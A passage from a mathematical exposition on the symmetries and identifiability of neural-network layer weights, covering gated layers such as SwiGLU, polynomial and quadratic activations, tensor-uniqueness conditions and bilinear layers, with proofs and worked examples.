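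Language modelling gives no obvious reason for an MLP to treat x and −x alike. Martinelli et al. and Theiss et al. experimented on much smaller networks, so their results do not show how often such groups occur in a language model. Exact duplicates and zero columns are easy to check for in the weights, but finding a large set of flips that cancels would require searching over subsets of units.

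## SwiGLU and other gated layers

A SwiGLU unit has one free scale, unlike a plain SiLU unit. The SwiGLU unit contributes o_i SiLU(g_i·x)(u_i·x) to the output. The up row u_i is outside the activation, so multiplying it by any nonzero number and dividing o_i by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

Take a unit with a single outgoing weight of 4 and an input for which g_i·x = 2 and u_i·x = 3. Its contribution is 4 × 1.7616 × 3 = 21.14. We can try two changes:

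- Multiplying the up row by −2 and dividing the outgoing weight by −2 gives −2 × 1.7616 × (−6), which is still 21.14.
- Doubling the gate row and halving the up row gives 4 × 3.9281 × 1.5 = 23.57.

The first change works on every input, even though the factor is negative. The second fails because SiLU(2z) is not 2 SiLU(z). To find out whether other changes work, including ones that mix several units, we need a version of the intertwiner group for layers with two branches.

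### The intertwiner definition for two branches

Let p and q be the vectors of gate and up pre-activations, with p_i = g_i·x and q_i = u_i·x. The outgoing matrix W₂ receives σ(p) ⊙ q, where σ is the gate activation and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Suppose we multiply the matrix of gate rows by A and the matrix of up rows by C. A change to W₂ can undo this if some invertible B satisfies

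σ(Ap) ⊙ (Cq) = B(σ(p) ⊙ q) for every p and q in ℝʰ

The new outgoing matrix is then W₂B⁻¹. The invertible triples (A, C, B) that satisfy this equation form a group, for the same reason as before.

To solve the equation, write out row i:

σ((Ap)_i)(c_i1 q_1 + … + c_ih q_h) = b_i1 σ(p_1)q_1 + … + b_ih σ(p_h)q_h

Both sides are linear in q and agree for every q, so the coefficients of each q_j must agree:

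c_ij σ((Ap)_i) = b_ij σ(p_j) for every p

Since C is invertible, row i has a nonzero entry c_ij. Suppose row i of A has a nonzero entry a_ik with k ≠ j. Varying p_k with p_j fixed leaves the right-hand side constant, while (Ap)_i takes every real value, so σ would have to be a constant function. Row i of A therefore has its only nonzero entry in column j.

This also settles C. If c_ik were nonzero for a second column k, the same argument would put the only nonzero entry of row i of A in column k as well as column j, which is impossible. And wherever c_ij is zero, b_ij is zero too. All three matrices are therefore monomial, with their nonzero entries in the same positions, and what remains is one equation per unit:

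σ(az) = (b/c)σ(z) for every number z

This is the single-unit equation for plain layers. For SiLU, its only solution is a = 1 and b = c. So A is a permutation matrix P, and C = B = DP, where D is any invertible diagonal matrix. Each unit's gate row is fixed, but its up row can be multiplied by any nonzero scale if its outgoing column is divided by the same scale.

The proof requires only that σ be nonconstant, whereas the monomial theorem for plain layers also required it to be non-affine. A plain layer with the identity activation allows any invertible mixing of its units, but in a gated layer the product with q prevents such mixing.

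### Comparison with ReLU

A SwiGLU layer with h hidden units has h continuous scaling symmetries, the same number as a plain ReLU layer. Each symmetry multiplies one of a unit's weight rows by a factor and divides its outgoing column by the same factor. The rescaled row is the incoming row in ReLU and the up row in SwiGLU. The factor must be positive for ReLU but can also be negative for SwiGLU, so SwiGLU's symmetry group has 2ʰh! connected components, compared with h! for ReLU.

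The gate row's length determines how sharply the gate opens, so it carries information about the function, as the incoming row's length does in a plain GELU layer. The up row's length carries none, because rescaling the outgoing column can compensate for it. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) give a formula for the matrix of a unit's second derivatives. It contains terms in g_i g_iᵀ and in g_i u_iᵀ + u_i g_iᵀ, but none in u_i u_iᵀ. The unit is therefore exactly linear along any direction perpendicular to the gate row, so only the product of the up row and the outgoing column matters there. Shi and Fu note that splitting the matrix o_i u_iᵀ into its two factors leaves one number undetermined.

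*Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that if the layer has biases, the up bias scales with the up row, and the gate and output biases stay the same. According to Shi and Fu, Dauphin and colleagues' original gated linear unit had biases on both branches, but Shazeer left them out of the transformers he tested.

### The permitted scales across the family

The derivation covers every gated layer whose gate activation σ is not constant. The gate row can be multiplied by a number λ only if there is some μ such that σ(λz) = μσ(z) for all z. The up row can be multiplied by any nonzero ν. The outgoing column must then be divided by μν.

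| Layer | Gate activation | Factor on gate row | Factor on up row | Outgoing column divided by | Free scales per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | Sigmoid | 1 | Any nonzero ν | ν | 1 |
| GEGLU | GELU | 1 | Any nonzero ν | ν | 1 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU | 1 | Any nonzero ν | ν | 1 |
| ReGLU | ReLU | Any positive λ | Any nonzero ν | λν | 2 |
| Bilinear | None | Any nonzero λ | Any nonzero ν | λν | 2 |

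In ReGLU, the gate row can be rescaled as well as the up row, because ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z) for positive λ. If the example unit used ReLU, it would contribute 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Multiplying its gate row by 5 and its up row by −2, and dividing its outgoing weight by −10, leaves the contribution unchanged at −0.4 × 10 × (−6) = 24.

In ReGLU, a unit's gate row can therefore be multiplied by a positive factor and its up row divided by the same factor without changing the function or the outgoing column. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) finds that this rescaling works for ReLU but generally fails for SiLU and GELU. Breslow also considers when a unit's gate and up rows can be exchanged. This requires σ(a)b = σ(b)a for all a and b, so σ(z)/z must be constant. Of the layers in the table, only the bilinear one meets this condition.

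Breslow compares the usual gated layer with one that applies the activation after multiplying the branches, so that unit i contributes o_i σ((g_i·x)(u_i·x)). For any σ, this version is unchanged by swapping g_i and u_i, or by multiplying one by a nonzero constant and dividing the other by it. With SiLU, however, multiplying u_i by a constant and dividing o_i by it no longer preserves the function, because the constant now passes through the activation. Both versions then have one continuous scale per unit, but it connects u_i and o_i in the usual layer and g_i and u_i in the other.

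Rescaling a SwiGLU gate is not even approximately safe in the way that it can be for a plain SiLU unit. If we double the gate row and halve the outgoing column, the contribution changes by

p_i(s(2p_i) − s(p_i)) q_i o_i

where s is the logistic function. In a plain SiLU layer the factor q_i is absent and the error never exceeds 0.208 times the length of the outgoing column. Here the up pre-activation multiplies it, so the error has no upper bound.

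### How recent papers state the group

Several papers from 2026 describe these changes, some more completely than others. Sweeney proves that a gated layer's function stays the same when we reorder its hidden units and flip the signs of any up rows and the matching outgoing columns (a signed permutation). The proposition is limited to signs because the paper studies length-preserving changes of coordinates, but a remark after it adds that any invertible diagonal matrix works in place of the signs.

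Sweeney explains that the signs can be chosen freely because they act on the linear branch and never reach the activation. These flips are separate from the sign flips of residual-stream coordinates in models with RMSNorm. A hidden-unit flip negates a row of the up matrix and a residual-stream flip negates a column, so applying them in either order gives the same result.

The full group appears in three other papers. Li and colleagues list it as all monomial matrices for SwiGLU and GEGLU, and list only permutations for plain GELU and SiLU. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, writes out how all three matrices change. The gate gets a permutation, and the up branch gets the same permutation followed by a diagonal matrix. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give the diagonal scaling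 for any gate activation and use it to align large models before averaging their weights.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* and Shirodkar's *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) consider the up–outgoing rescaling only for positive factors. Shirodkar also observes that SwiGLU has as many continuous symmetries as ReLU, but they act on a different pair of matrices, and that rescaling the gate alone is not a symmetry.

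*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* lists only permutations as symmetries of SwiGLU, GLU, GEGLU and ReGLU, and designs its optimizer updates around them. Permutations preserve the function, but the list omits one continuous scale per unit in SwiGLU, GLU and GEGLU, and two in ReGLU. Two SwiGLU units that differ only by a scale of −1 make the same contribution, even though their up rows point in opposite directions, as do their outgoing columns. Someone who allows only for reordering would conclude that these units are unrelated, or even opposed.

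### A check on stored models

In a real model, rounding can make a change that is exact in algebra only approximate. Multiplying a 16-bit weight by 3 may require more digits than the format holds, so the stored result is slightly wrong. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so the result is exact unless it overflows or underflows.

Koike-Akino restricts the diagonal matrix to powers of two for this reason. He wants to make model files smaller. Equivalent weights can have different compressed sizes, so he searches among them for a version that compresses better. On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, he accepted a change only if the stored model's outputs on the sampled inputs had exactly zero error. The search reduced the compressed file by 14,416 bytes, less than 0.01% of its size. On the 360-million-parameter version, it saved 14,205 bytes.

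The zero error confirms that weights can remain equivalent when stored at 16-bit precision. It does not test the SwiGLU scaling alone, because the search also included permutations and changes to the attention layers. Separately, Koike-Akino applied eight random permutations to 32 neighbouring units in a SwiGLU layer of Qwen3. All eight preserved the layer's function and reduced the compressed size of those weights by 18 to 92 bytes, but this test involved no rescaling. Sweeney's most extensive numerical checks concern the residual stream rather than the hidden units of gated layers.

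### Units that share a gate row

The group contains only the changes that work for every p and q. A particular layer can have others, which we can find directly from its formula. Suppose that k units have the same gate row g. Stack their up rows in a matrix U and put their outgoing columns side by side in a matrix V. Together they contribute

SiLU(g·x) VUx

so the function depends only on the product VU. For any invertible k × k matrix M, replacing U by MU and V by VM⁻¹ leaves it unchanged. With two units, for example, we can replace u_1 by u_1 + u_2 and o_2 by o_2 − o_1. The group of scalings already supplies k of the k² dimensions of M, which leaves k² − k extra ones.

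Within such a set, as in a layer without an activation, the up rows can be any basis of the space they span, provided the outgoing columns change to match. Any interpretation of one of these up rows as a feature therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of basis.

Duplicate units are redundant in a plain layer, but in a gated layer, k units with the same gate row can together apply a linear map of rank k, scaled by their shared gate value. If their up rows and their outgoing columns are both linearly independent, no smaller set of units with that gate row can compute the same function. The extra freedom can therefore occur in a layer that has no redundant units.

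For ReGLU, the gate rows need only be positive multiples of one another, since rescaling can make them equal.

### Flipping a gate's sign

SiLU is an even-plus-linear activation, with SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z. Reversing the sign of unit i's gate row, with everything else unchanged, therefore removes

(g_i·x)(u_i·x) o_i

from the output. In a plain layer the remainder is linear, whereas here it is quadratic. Flipping the gates of a set S of units preserves the function exactly when these remainders cancel:

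Σ (g_i·x)(u_i·x) o_i = 0 for every x

where the sum runs over S. GEGLU and ReGLU have the same condition, because GELU and ReLU satisfy the same identity. For the original GLU, s(−z) = 1 − s(z), so we flip the outgoing column along with the gate row. This removes only the linear term (u_i·x)o_i, and the flips preserve the function when Σ o_i u_iᵀ = 0.

A single SwiGLU unit never meets the condition unless one of its rows or its outgoing column is zero. Two units can meet it, as the following identity shows:

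SiLU(p)q − SiLU(q)p = SiLU(−p)q − SiLU(−q)p

Substituting SiLU(p) = SiLU(−p) + p and SiLU(q) = SiLU(−q) + q on the left proves the identity, because the extra terms, pq and −qp, cancel. At p = 1 and q = 2, both sides equal −0.299.

The left-hand side is a layer with inputs p and q and two units. The first unit has gate row (1, 0), up row (0, 1) and outgoing weight 1, and the second has gate row (0, 1), up row (1, 0) and outgoing weight −1. Negating both gate rows gives the right-hand side. No element of the group can do this, since permutations and scalings of the up rows never negate a gate row. Two units are enough for the flips to cancel here even though their gate rows are perpendicular, whereas a plain GELU layer needs at least three units unless their rows are parallel.

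We can describe every case for two units with nonzero weights. Their outgoing columns must be parallel, and the products (g_1·x)(u_1·x) and (g_2·x)(u_2·x) must be proportional. A product of two linear functions factors in only one way, apart from order and scale, so either the gate rows are parallel to each other and so are the up rows, or each unit's gate row is parallel to the other's up row, as in the example.

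Rearranging the identity gives

SiLU(p)q − SiLU(−p)q = SiLU(q)p − SiLU(−q)p

Each side equals pq, so two SwiGLU units with opposite gate rows, the same up row and opposite outgoing columns together compute exactly what one bilinear unit computes. The gate and up rows of such a pair can therefore be exchanged, even though those of a single SwiGLU unit can't.

### How the function determines gate signs

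Shi and Fu use the even-plus-linear property to separate the signs of the gates from the other weights. For a SwiGLU layer f without biases, they split the output into an even part and an odd part:

- (f(x) + f(−x))/2 = ½ Σ (g_i·x)(u_i·x) o_i
- (f(x) − f(−x))/2 = ½ Σ (g_i·x) tanh(g_i·x/2) (u_i·x) o_i

Negating a gate row changes the sign of its term in the even part but leaves the odd part unchanged, because z tanh(z/2) is the same at z and −z. The odd part therefore determines everything about the unit except the sign of its gate, and the even part determines that sign unless negating some set of gate rows leaves the even part unchanged. Negating every gate row in a layer therefore preserves f exactly when the even part is zero, that is, when f(−x) = −f(x) for every x.

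Adding a SwiGLU layer's outputs at x and −x removes the activation function and leaves the output of a bilinear layer with the same weights, so the SwiGLU layer's even part is half that bilinear output. This works only without biases, because with them the pre-activations at x and −x would not be exact opposites.

### No further equivalences for generic weights

The odd part also lets us prove that a bias-free SwiGLU layer has no equivalences beyond those already described. Put units into the same class if their gate rows are equal or opposite, ignoring units whose gate row is zero, since they contribute nothing. For class c, with gate row g_c, let M_c be the sum of o_i u_iᵀ over its units. The odd part of the function is then

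½ Σ (g_c·x) tanh(g_c·x/2) M_c x

If two layers compute the same function, their difference is a sum of the same form that is zero everywhere, where each M_c is now the difference between the two layers' matrices. We want to show that every M_c is zero.

Set x = tv for positive t, choosing v so that the numbers a_c = abs(g_c·v) are all different and none is zero. Dividing out the common factors leaves

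Σ a_c tanh(a_c t/2) M_c v = 0

Since tanh(at/2) = 1 − 2/(1 + e^(at)), letting t grow shows that Σ a_c M_c v = 0. Removing this constant part leaves

Σ a_c M_c v/(1 + e^(a_c t)) = 0

The term with the smallest a_c shrinks most slowly, so its M_c v must be zero, or it would dominate the others for large t. Repeating the argument shows that M_c v is zero for each remaining term in turn. Almost every v is a valid choice, so every M_c is zero.

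Two such layers therefore compute the same function exactly when each class has the same matrix M_c in both and their even parts agree. If no two gate rows in a layer are equal or opposite, and no row or outgoing column is zero, each M_c is a single matrix o_i u_iᵀ. Any other layer of the same width with the same function must then have one unit per class. That unit's up row and outgoing column can differ from the original unit's only by reciprocal factors, and its gate row only in sign. The only equivalent layers of the same width therefore come from permutations, the free scales and cancelling gate flips.

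The same proof works for GEGLU if we differentiate three times with respect to t. This turns each term into a polynomial times a Gaussian, as in the proof for plain GELU layers.

For generic weights, no gate flips cancel either. Cancellation requires a symmetric matrix of coefficients to vanish for each output coordinate. With 768 inputs and 768 outputs, that is about 227 million equations, compared with about 590,000 for a plain GELU layer. But a gated layer with as many parameters as Shazeer's 3,072-unit MLP has only about 4.7 million weights. Generic SwiGLU and GEGLU layers without biases are therefore identifiable up to the two-branch group. Shared gate rows are the easier exception to find in a trained model, because comparing gate rows in pairs is enough.

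## Quadratic and polynomial activations

The intertwiner group of z^r, for a whole number r ≥ 2, consists of all monomial matrices, because (λz)^r = λ^r z^r for every nonzero λ. Godfrey and colleagues describe the compensating map as raising each entry of the matrix to the r-th power, so multiplying w_i and b_i by λ requires dividing o_i by λ^r. If r is even, λ^r is always positive, so this rescaling cannot flip the sign of the outgoing column o_i.

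A polynomial with several terms has a much smaller group. If σ contains both z^a and z^b, then λ^a and λ^b must both equal μ, so λ is 1 or −1, and −1 works only if all the exponents have the same parity. The group of z⁴ + z² contains sign flips, while the group of z³ + z² contains only permutations.

### One output determines only a matrix

A quadratic layer without biases and with a single output computes

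f(x) = Σ o_i (w_i·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = Σ o_i w_i w_iᵀ

and each o_i is a number. Two sets of weights compute the same function exactly when they give the same symmetric matrix M. This leaves much more freedom than the intertwiner group. For example,

x² + y² = ((x + y)/√2)² + ((x − y)/√2)²

The left-hand side is a layer with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the right-hand side is the same layer with its rows rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating by any other angle also gives the same function, but the only rotations in the intertwiner group for two units are by multiples of 90 degrees. A transformation is in the group only if W₂ can recover every hidden activation, whereas here only one weighted sum of the activations has to stay the same.

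To describe this freedom in general, we first rescale each unit so that its outgoing weight is 1 or −1. Let W hold the incoming rows and let D be the diagonal matrix of outgoing weights, so that M = WᵀDW. Replacing W by AW preserves M whenever AᵀDA = D. If all the signs agree, A can be any orthogonal matrix. If p of the signs are positive and q are negative, A can be any element of the indefinite orthogonal group O(p, q), which preserves a sum of p squares minus a sum of q squares. When the rows of W are linearly independent, these are the only equivalent weights of the same width, apart from reordering and rescaling units. The rows of any equivalent layer must span the same space, so they equal AW for some invertible A, which must satisfy AᵀDA = D once the units are ordered so that the signs match.

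With mixed signs, the equivalent weights can be arbitrarily large. One instance is

x² − y² = (1.25x + 0.75y)² − (0.75x + 1.25y)²

and repeating the same change makes both rows grow without limit, while the two contributions increasingly cancel. With equal positive signs this can't happen, because the squared row lengths sum to the trace of M.

One-output quadratic layers with at least two units have extra equivalences for all weights, whereas GELU and SwiGLU layers have them only for special weights. With 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden units, such a quadratic layer has 2,362,368 weights, but its function depends only on the symmetric matrix M, which has 295,296 independent entries. For generic weights, at least 2,067,072 dimensions of weight changes therefore preserve the function, and only 3,072 of these are rescalings.

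The 45-degree identity also gives a symmetry for squared ReLU, the activation in Nemotron 3's expert layers. Its intertwiner group allows only positive λ, with μ = λ². But squared ReLU satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = z², so negating unit i's incoming row and outgoing column o_i subtracts o_i z_i² from the output. If four units have the rows from the identity and outgoing weights 1, 1, −1 and −1, flipping all four together leaves the function unchanged because the subtracted terms cancel. Like the GELU flips, this requires special weights.

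Higher powers usually remove the continuous freedom even with one output. Rotating x³ + y³ by 45 degrees gives a different function, (x³ + 3xy²)/√2. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) applies the theorem in its title to one-output networks. The theorem gives the dimension of the set of functions that such a layer can compute. For r ≥ 3, this dimension is the number of weights minus one scale per unit, or the number of polynomial coefficients if that is smaller, with four exceptions. One exception is a layer of seven cubed units with five inputs. It has 35 weights after subtracting the scales, and a cubic in five variables has 35 coefficients, but the layer's functions fill fewer than 35 dimensions. For r = 2, every layer with at least two units but fewer units than inputs is an exception. Wider quadratic layers are not exceptions, but only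 because they can produce every quadratic form, and their weights still aren't identifiable.

### A second output fixes the directions

Suppose the layer has two outputs, x² + y² and x² + 2y². With u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, the second output is 1.5u² − uv + 1.5v². No outgoing weights on u² and v² can produce the term uv, so the 45-degree rotation no longer preserves the function.

We can show that no other pair of directions works either. In any two-unit layer with these outputs, some combination of the outputs cancels the first unit, leaving a multiple of (w_2·x)². That combination has the form

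s(x² + y²) + t(x² + 2y²) = (s + t)x² + (s + 2t)y²

which is a multiple of one square only if one of its coefficients is zero. So w_2 lies along one of the axes. By the same argument w_1 also lies along an axis, and it must be the other one, since the outputs involve both x² and y². The function therefore determines the rows up to order and scale.

This works because the outputs combine the units in different proportions. If the outputs were x² + y² and 2x² + 2y², every rotation of (x, y) would still leave both unchanged.

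### Rank-one terms and Kruskal's condition

For a quadratic layer with any number of outputs, we can collect the coefficients in a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor:

T = Σ w_i ⊗ w_i ⊗ o_i, with entries T_jkl = Σ w_ij w_ik o_il

Both sums run over the hidden units. Output l is the sum of T_jkl x_j x_k over j and k. Because T is symmetric in j and k, the function determines T, just as it determined M. Each term w_i ⊗ w_i ⊗ o_i is a rank-one tensor, a product of three vectors, and determines w_i and o_i up to the unit's scale. So the weights are identifiable exactly when T splits into h such terms in only one way. For the activation z^r, each w_i appears r times in its term. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) uses this correspondence to apply uniqueness theorems for tensors to networks.

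Kruskal's sufficient condition for uniqueness uses the k-rank of a set of vectors, the largest k such that every k of them are linearly independent. The ordinary rank requires only that some k of them are. For example, (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) have rank 2 but k-rank 1. Let k_W be the k-rank of the incoming rows and k_O that of the outgoing columns. If

2k_W + k_O ≥ 2h + 2

then any other quadratic layer with h units and the same function has the same weights up to order and scale. For the activation z^r, Usevich and colleagues prove a condition equivalent to r·k_W + k_O ≥ 2h + r, with k_W at least 2 and k_O at least 1.

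The condition agrees with the small examples. With one output, k_O is at most 1 and k_W is at most h, so the condition never holds for squares. With two outputs and independent rows, it holds exactly when no two outgoing columns are parallel, for any number of units.

If the power r is at least 2h − 1, the weights are identifiable exactly when no two incoming rows are parallel and no outgoing column is zero. Both conditions are necessary for any r, because a unit with a zero outgoing column is redundant and units with parallel incoming rows can be rescaled into duplicates.

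### Layers four times as wide as the input

A transformer's MLP often has d inputs, 4d hidden units and d outputs. Neither k-rank can exceed d, so 2k_W + k_O is at most 3d, while Kruskal's condition requires at least 8d + 2. At d = 768, the maximum is 2,304 and the requirement is 6,146. With a quadratic activation, the condition can hold only up to about 1.5d hidden units. With 4d units and generic weights, the corresponding condition for higher powers holds only if the activation is at least the eighth power.

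The condition is only sufficient, so the weights of such a layer may still be identifiable. Usevich and colleagues note that the weights of a layer with squared activations cannot be identifiable if it has more than d(d + 1)/2 hidden units, which is 295,296 for d = 768. They also cite generic identifiability results that allow up to d(d − 1)/2 hidden units, or 294,528. These results are for layers whose output is at least as wide as the hidden layer, so they do not directly cover an MLP that projects back down to width d.

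After subtracting the scales, the layer has 4d(2d − 1) free weights, and its function has d²(d + 1)/2 coefficients. For d from 2 to 14 there are more free weights than coefficients, so some continuous family of weights computes the same function, beyond those related by rescaling.

For even d ≥ 20, we can prove that generic weights have no such family apart from rescalings. We start by choosing convenient weights. We divide the outputs into pairs and assign eight hidden units to each pair. Each unit's outgoing column is nonzero only in the two entries for its pair, no two columns in the same group of eight are parallel, and all incoming rows are generic.

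Suppose small changes δw_i and δo_i leave the function unchanged to first order. For one pair of outputs, this means

2 Σ_group (w_i·x)(δw_i·x) o_i + Σ_all (w_i·x)² δo_i = 0

where we keep only the pair's two entries of each column. On inputs where the group's eight pre-activations are all zero, only the terms from the other 4d − 8 units remain. These inputs form a space with d − 8 dimensions. On that space, the squares of 4d − 8 generic linear functions are linearly independent if 4d − 8 ≤ (d − 8)(d − 7)/2, which holds from d = 20. So δo_i is zero in these two entries for every unit outside the group.

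The remaining terms involve only the eight units in the group. Their rows are independent, so the coefficient of each product (w_i·x)(w_j·x) must be zero. Since o_i and o_j are not parallel, δw_i must be a multiple of w_i, which leaves only rescalings.

If the derivative of the function with respect to the weights has the largest possible rank at one weight setting, it has that rank at generic settings. Usevich and colleagues show that generic weights then have only finitely many equivalents, apart from permutations and rescalings. They call this finite identifiability. Global identifiability means that generic weights have no equivalents except permutations and rescalings. Our calculation proves only finite identifiability for the 4d layer. Usevich and colleagues also mention theorems that link the two notions for layers of this kind, which might let us prove global identifiability too.

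### Deep networks of powers

In deep networks, each hidden layer has its own permutations and nonzero scales. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) credits Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019) with describing these changes for networks without biases. It also credits them with the conjecture that, for fixed widths without single-unit bottlenecks, a high enough activation power makes the set of computable functions as large as the number of weights and scales permits.

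Finkel and colleagues proved this conjecture. Suppose two networks compute the same function, and let p_i and q_i be the pre-activations in their last hidden layers, written as polynomials in the input. Each output gives an equation

Σ o_i p_i^r = Σ o_i′ q_i^r

where o_i and o_i′ are now the outgoing weights to that output. If r is large enough, the r-th powers of any fixed number of polynomials are linearly independent unless two of the polynomials are proportional. For generic weights, each p_i must therefore be proportional to some q_j. This matches the last hidden layers up to order and scale, and the same argument then works backwards through the earlier layers.

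Usevich and colleagues instead derive the identifiability of a deep network from that of two-layer networks. For each hidden layer, they take the two-layer network formed by its incoming and outgoing weight matrices, but reduce the input width to the smallest width of any earlier layer, including the deep network's input. The deep network is finitely identifiable if all these two-layer networks are. The table compares the resulting conditions for power activations without biases, where D is the largest hidden width, n_ℓ is the width of hidden layer ℓ, and all input and hidden widths are at least 2.

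| Source | Widths | Powers | Identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkel and colleagues | Any | Above 24D² − 36D + 13 | Global |
| Finkel and colleagues | All equal, including the output | At least 2 | Finite |
| Usevich and colleagues | Never increasing | At least 2, or 3 in the last hidden layer if there is one output | Finite |
| Usevich and colleagues | Any | At least 2n_ℓ − 1 in layer ℓ | Finite |
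| Massarenti and Mella | Any, with at least two outputs | At least 2n_ℓ − 1 in layer ℓ | Global |

For hidden layers of width 10, the first row requires a power above 2,053, while the last two require only 19. Part of the difference comes from the independence theorem for powers. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) states a sharper form of this theorem, due to Newman and Slater. With that form, the argument of Finkel and colleagues would need only a power above 360.

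Networks that narrow and then widen again can use lower powers. If the narrowest layer has 10 units, Usevich and colleagues' condition allows later quadratic layers of up to 18 units, and the generic results they cite raise this limit to 45.

Some networks need powers that grow with the width for their weights to be identifiable. Massarenti and Mella give a family of examples, including one with widths 2, 10, 2 and 1 that uses the 13th power in the first hidden layer and the cube in the second. It has 30 weights after subtracting one scale per hidden neuron. Its output is a combination of the cubes of two polynomials of degree 13 in two variables, which have 14 coefficients each. The functions therefore fill at most 28 dimensions, too few for the 30 weights to be identifiable. Raising the first-layer power to 19 makes them identifiable.

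Usevich and colleagues conjecture that their two-layer criterion implies global identifiability. The result of Massarenti and Mella proves part of this, but the other cases are open. Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only generic weights. The following example from Usevich and colleagues shows how special weights can fail. A network with two quadratic hidden layers has the outputs (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². There are two ways to compute them:

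- The first hidden layer squares x and y, and the second squares x² + y² and x² − y².
- The first hidden layer squares x + y and x − y, and the second squares x² + y² and 2xy.

The second network computes its second output using the identity (x² − y²)² = (x² + y²)² − (2xy)². Permutations and rescalings cannot turn one network into the other, even though each pair of consecutive weight matrices is identifiable on its own.

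Biases change the conditions only slightly. We can treat them as weights from an extra input that always equals 1, and carry this constant through each layer. Usevich and colleagues use this construction to show that networks with square activations remain finitely identifiable if their widths never increase. They also show that 2n_ℓ − 1 becomes 2n_ℓ + 1 in the condition for general widths.

### Activations with several terms

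With a polynomial activation σ(z) = Σ a_k z^k and no biases, the degree-k part of a one-hidden-layer network's output is a_k Σ o_i (w_i·x)^k. Two sets of weights compute the same function only if they agree on every part. For example, if σ(z) = z² + z³ and two units have weight rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights of 1, rotating the rows preserves the quadratic part, x² + y², but changes the cubic part, x³ + y³. Having terms of different degrees also fixes each unit's scale, because multiplying w_i by λ > 0 would require dividing o_i by λ^k for every degree k in σ.

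*Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions* extends the independence theorem from powers to such activations. Kohn and colleagues conjecture that for any k, almost every polynomial σ of sufficiently high degree makes σ(p_1), …, σ(p_k) linearly independent whenever the polynomials p_1, …, p_k are distinct and not constant. A version for polynomials that are zero at the origin would imply that the weights of a network without biases are identifiable up to permutations exactly when every unit has a nonzero row and column and no two units in a layer have the same row. This criterion would apply to every weight setting, whereas the results in the table cover only generic weights.

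They prove this characterization for almost every activation of high enough degree with σ(0) = 0 in three cases:

- networks with one hidden layer
- deep networks in which every hidden layer has a single unit
- deep networks in which the degree of the activation grows fast enough from layer to layer

The required degrees are very high. For one hidden layer of h units, the paper gives a bound of 7h², but its theorem yields 8h², which is about 75 million when h = 3,072. For two hidden layers of width 2, the bounds are 32 in the first layer and 714 in the second.

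For deep networks that use the same activation throughout, the general statement is a conjecture. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) proves a weaker result, that generic weights have only finitely many equivalents when σ is a generic polynomial of large degree. Kohn and colleagues also give specific activations for which the full characterization holds at any depth. One is (z + 1)^r − 1, where r is at least 4D² − 1 and D is again the largest hidden width. The characterization holds for this activation only in networks without biases, because with biases the activation is equivalent to a shifted copy of z^r and every unit can again be rescaled.

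## Bilinear layers and their third-order tensor

A quadratic layer squares one linear function of the input in each hidden unit. A bilinear layer multiplies two:

MLP(x) = Σ o_i (w_i·x)(v_i·x)

A single unit's contribution stays the same if we multiply w_i by any nonzero λ and v_i by any nonzero ν and divide o_i by λν, or if we swap w_i and v_i. Nothing else preserves it, because a product of two linear functions factors in only one way, apart from order and scale.

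The two-branch definition used for SwiGLU includes the permutations and both scales, but it does not include the swap because it transforms each branch separately. With the swaps included, the group for h hidden units has 2h continuous dimensions, twice as many as SwiGLU's. It has 8ʰh! separate pieces, because each unit has two independent signs and an optional swap, and the h units can be permuted.

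### One readout direction

Suppose we look at the output only along one direction r, which gives the number r·MLP(x). Unit i enters with coefficient r·o_i. If none of these coefficients is zero, we can multiply each one into w_i, so that they all become 1. With the rows w_i stacked in W and the rows v_i in V, the readout is

f(x) = Σ (w_i·x)(v_i·x) = xᵀWᵀVx

For any invertible A, we can replace W by AW and V by A⁻ᵀV, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. The product WᵀV stays the same because AᵀA⁻ᵀ = I. A diagonal A only rescales the two rows of each unit, but any other A mixes units or reorders them. For example, with W = V = I and A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), we get

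x_1² + x_2² = (x_1 + x_2)x_1 + x_2(x_2 − x_1)

A quadratic layer with equal signs allows only orthogonal A, because the same rows appear in both factors.

Layers with different matrices WᵀV can still compute the same function f. If K is antisymmetric (Kᵀ = −K), then xᵀKx equals its own negative, so it is zero for every x. We can therefore add any antisymmetric matrix to WᵀV without changing f, as long as h units can still produce the sum, which is always possible when the layer has at least as many units as inputs. Swapping w_i and v_i is a special case, since it adds the antisymmetric matrix v_i w_iᵀ − w_i v_iᵀ.

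### Several readouts

Now add a second output, in which the units have coefficients c_1, …, c_h. It equals xᵀWᵀDVx, where D is the diagonal matrix of these coefficients. If the rows of W are linearly independent, and those of V are too, the change by A preserves WᵀDV only if AD = DA. Entry by entry, this means

a_ij (c_i − c_j) = 0

The first output has coefficients of 1, so each c_i is the ratio of unit i's two outgoing weights. If the c_i are all different, A must be diagonal. With more than two outputs, A must be diagonal if no two outgoing columns are parallel, but units with parallel columns can still mix.

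This calculation keeps each matrix WᵀDV fixed, but the function determines only its symmetric part. Adding a different antisymmetric matrix for each output leaves the function unchanged, so weights with distinct ratios may still have equivalent weights that no diagonal A produces.

### The interaction tensor

To remove the hidden part, we symmetrize. For output k, let

S_k = Σ o_ki (w_i v_iᵀ + v_i w_iᵀ)/2

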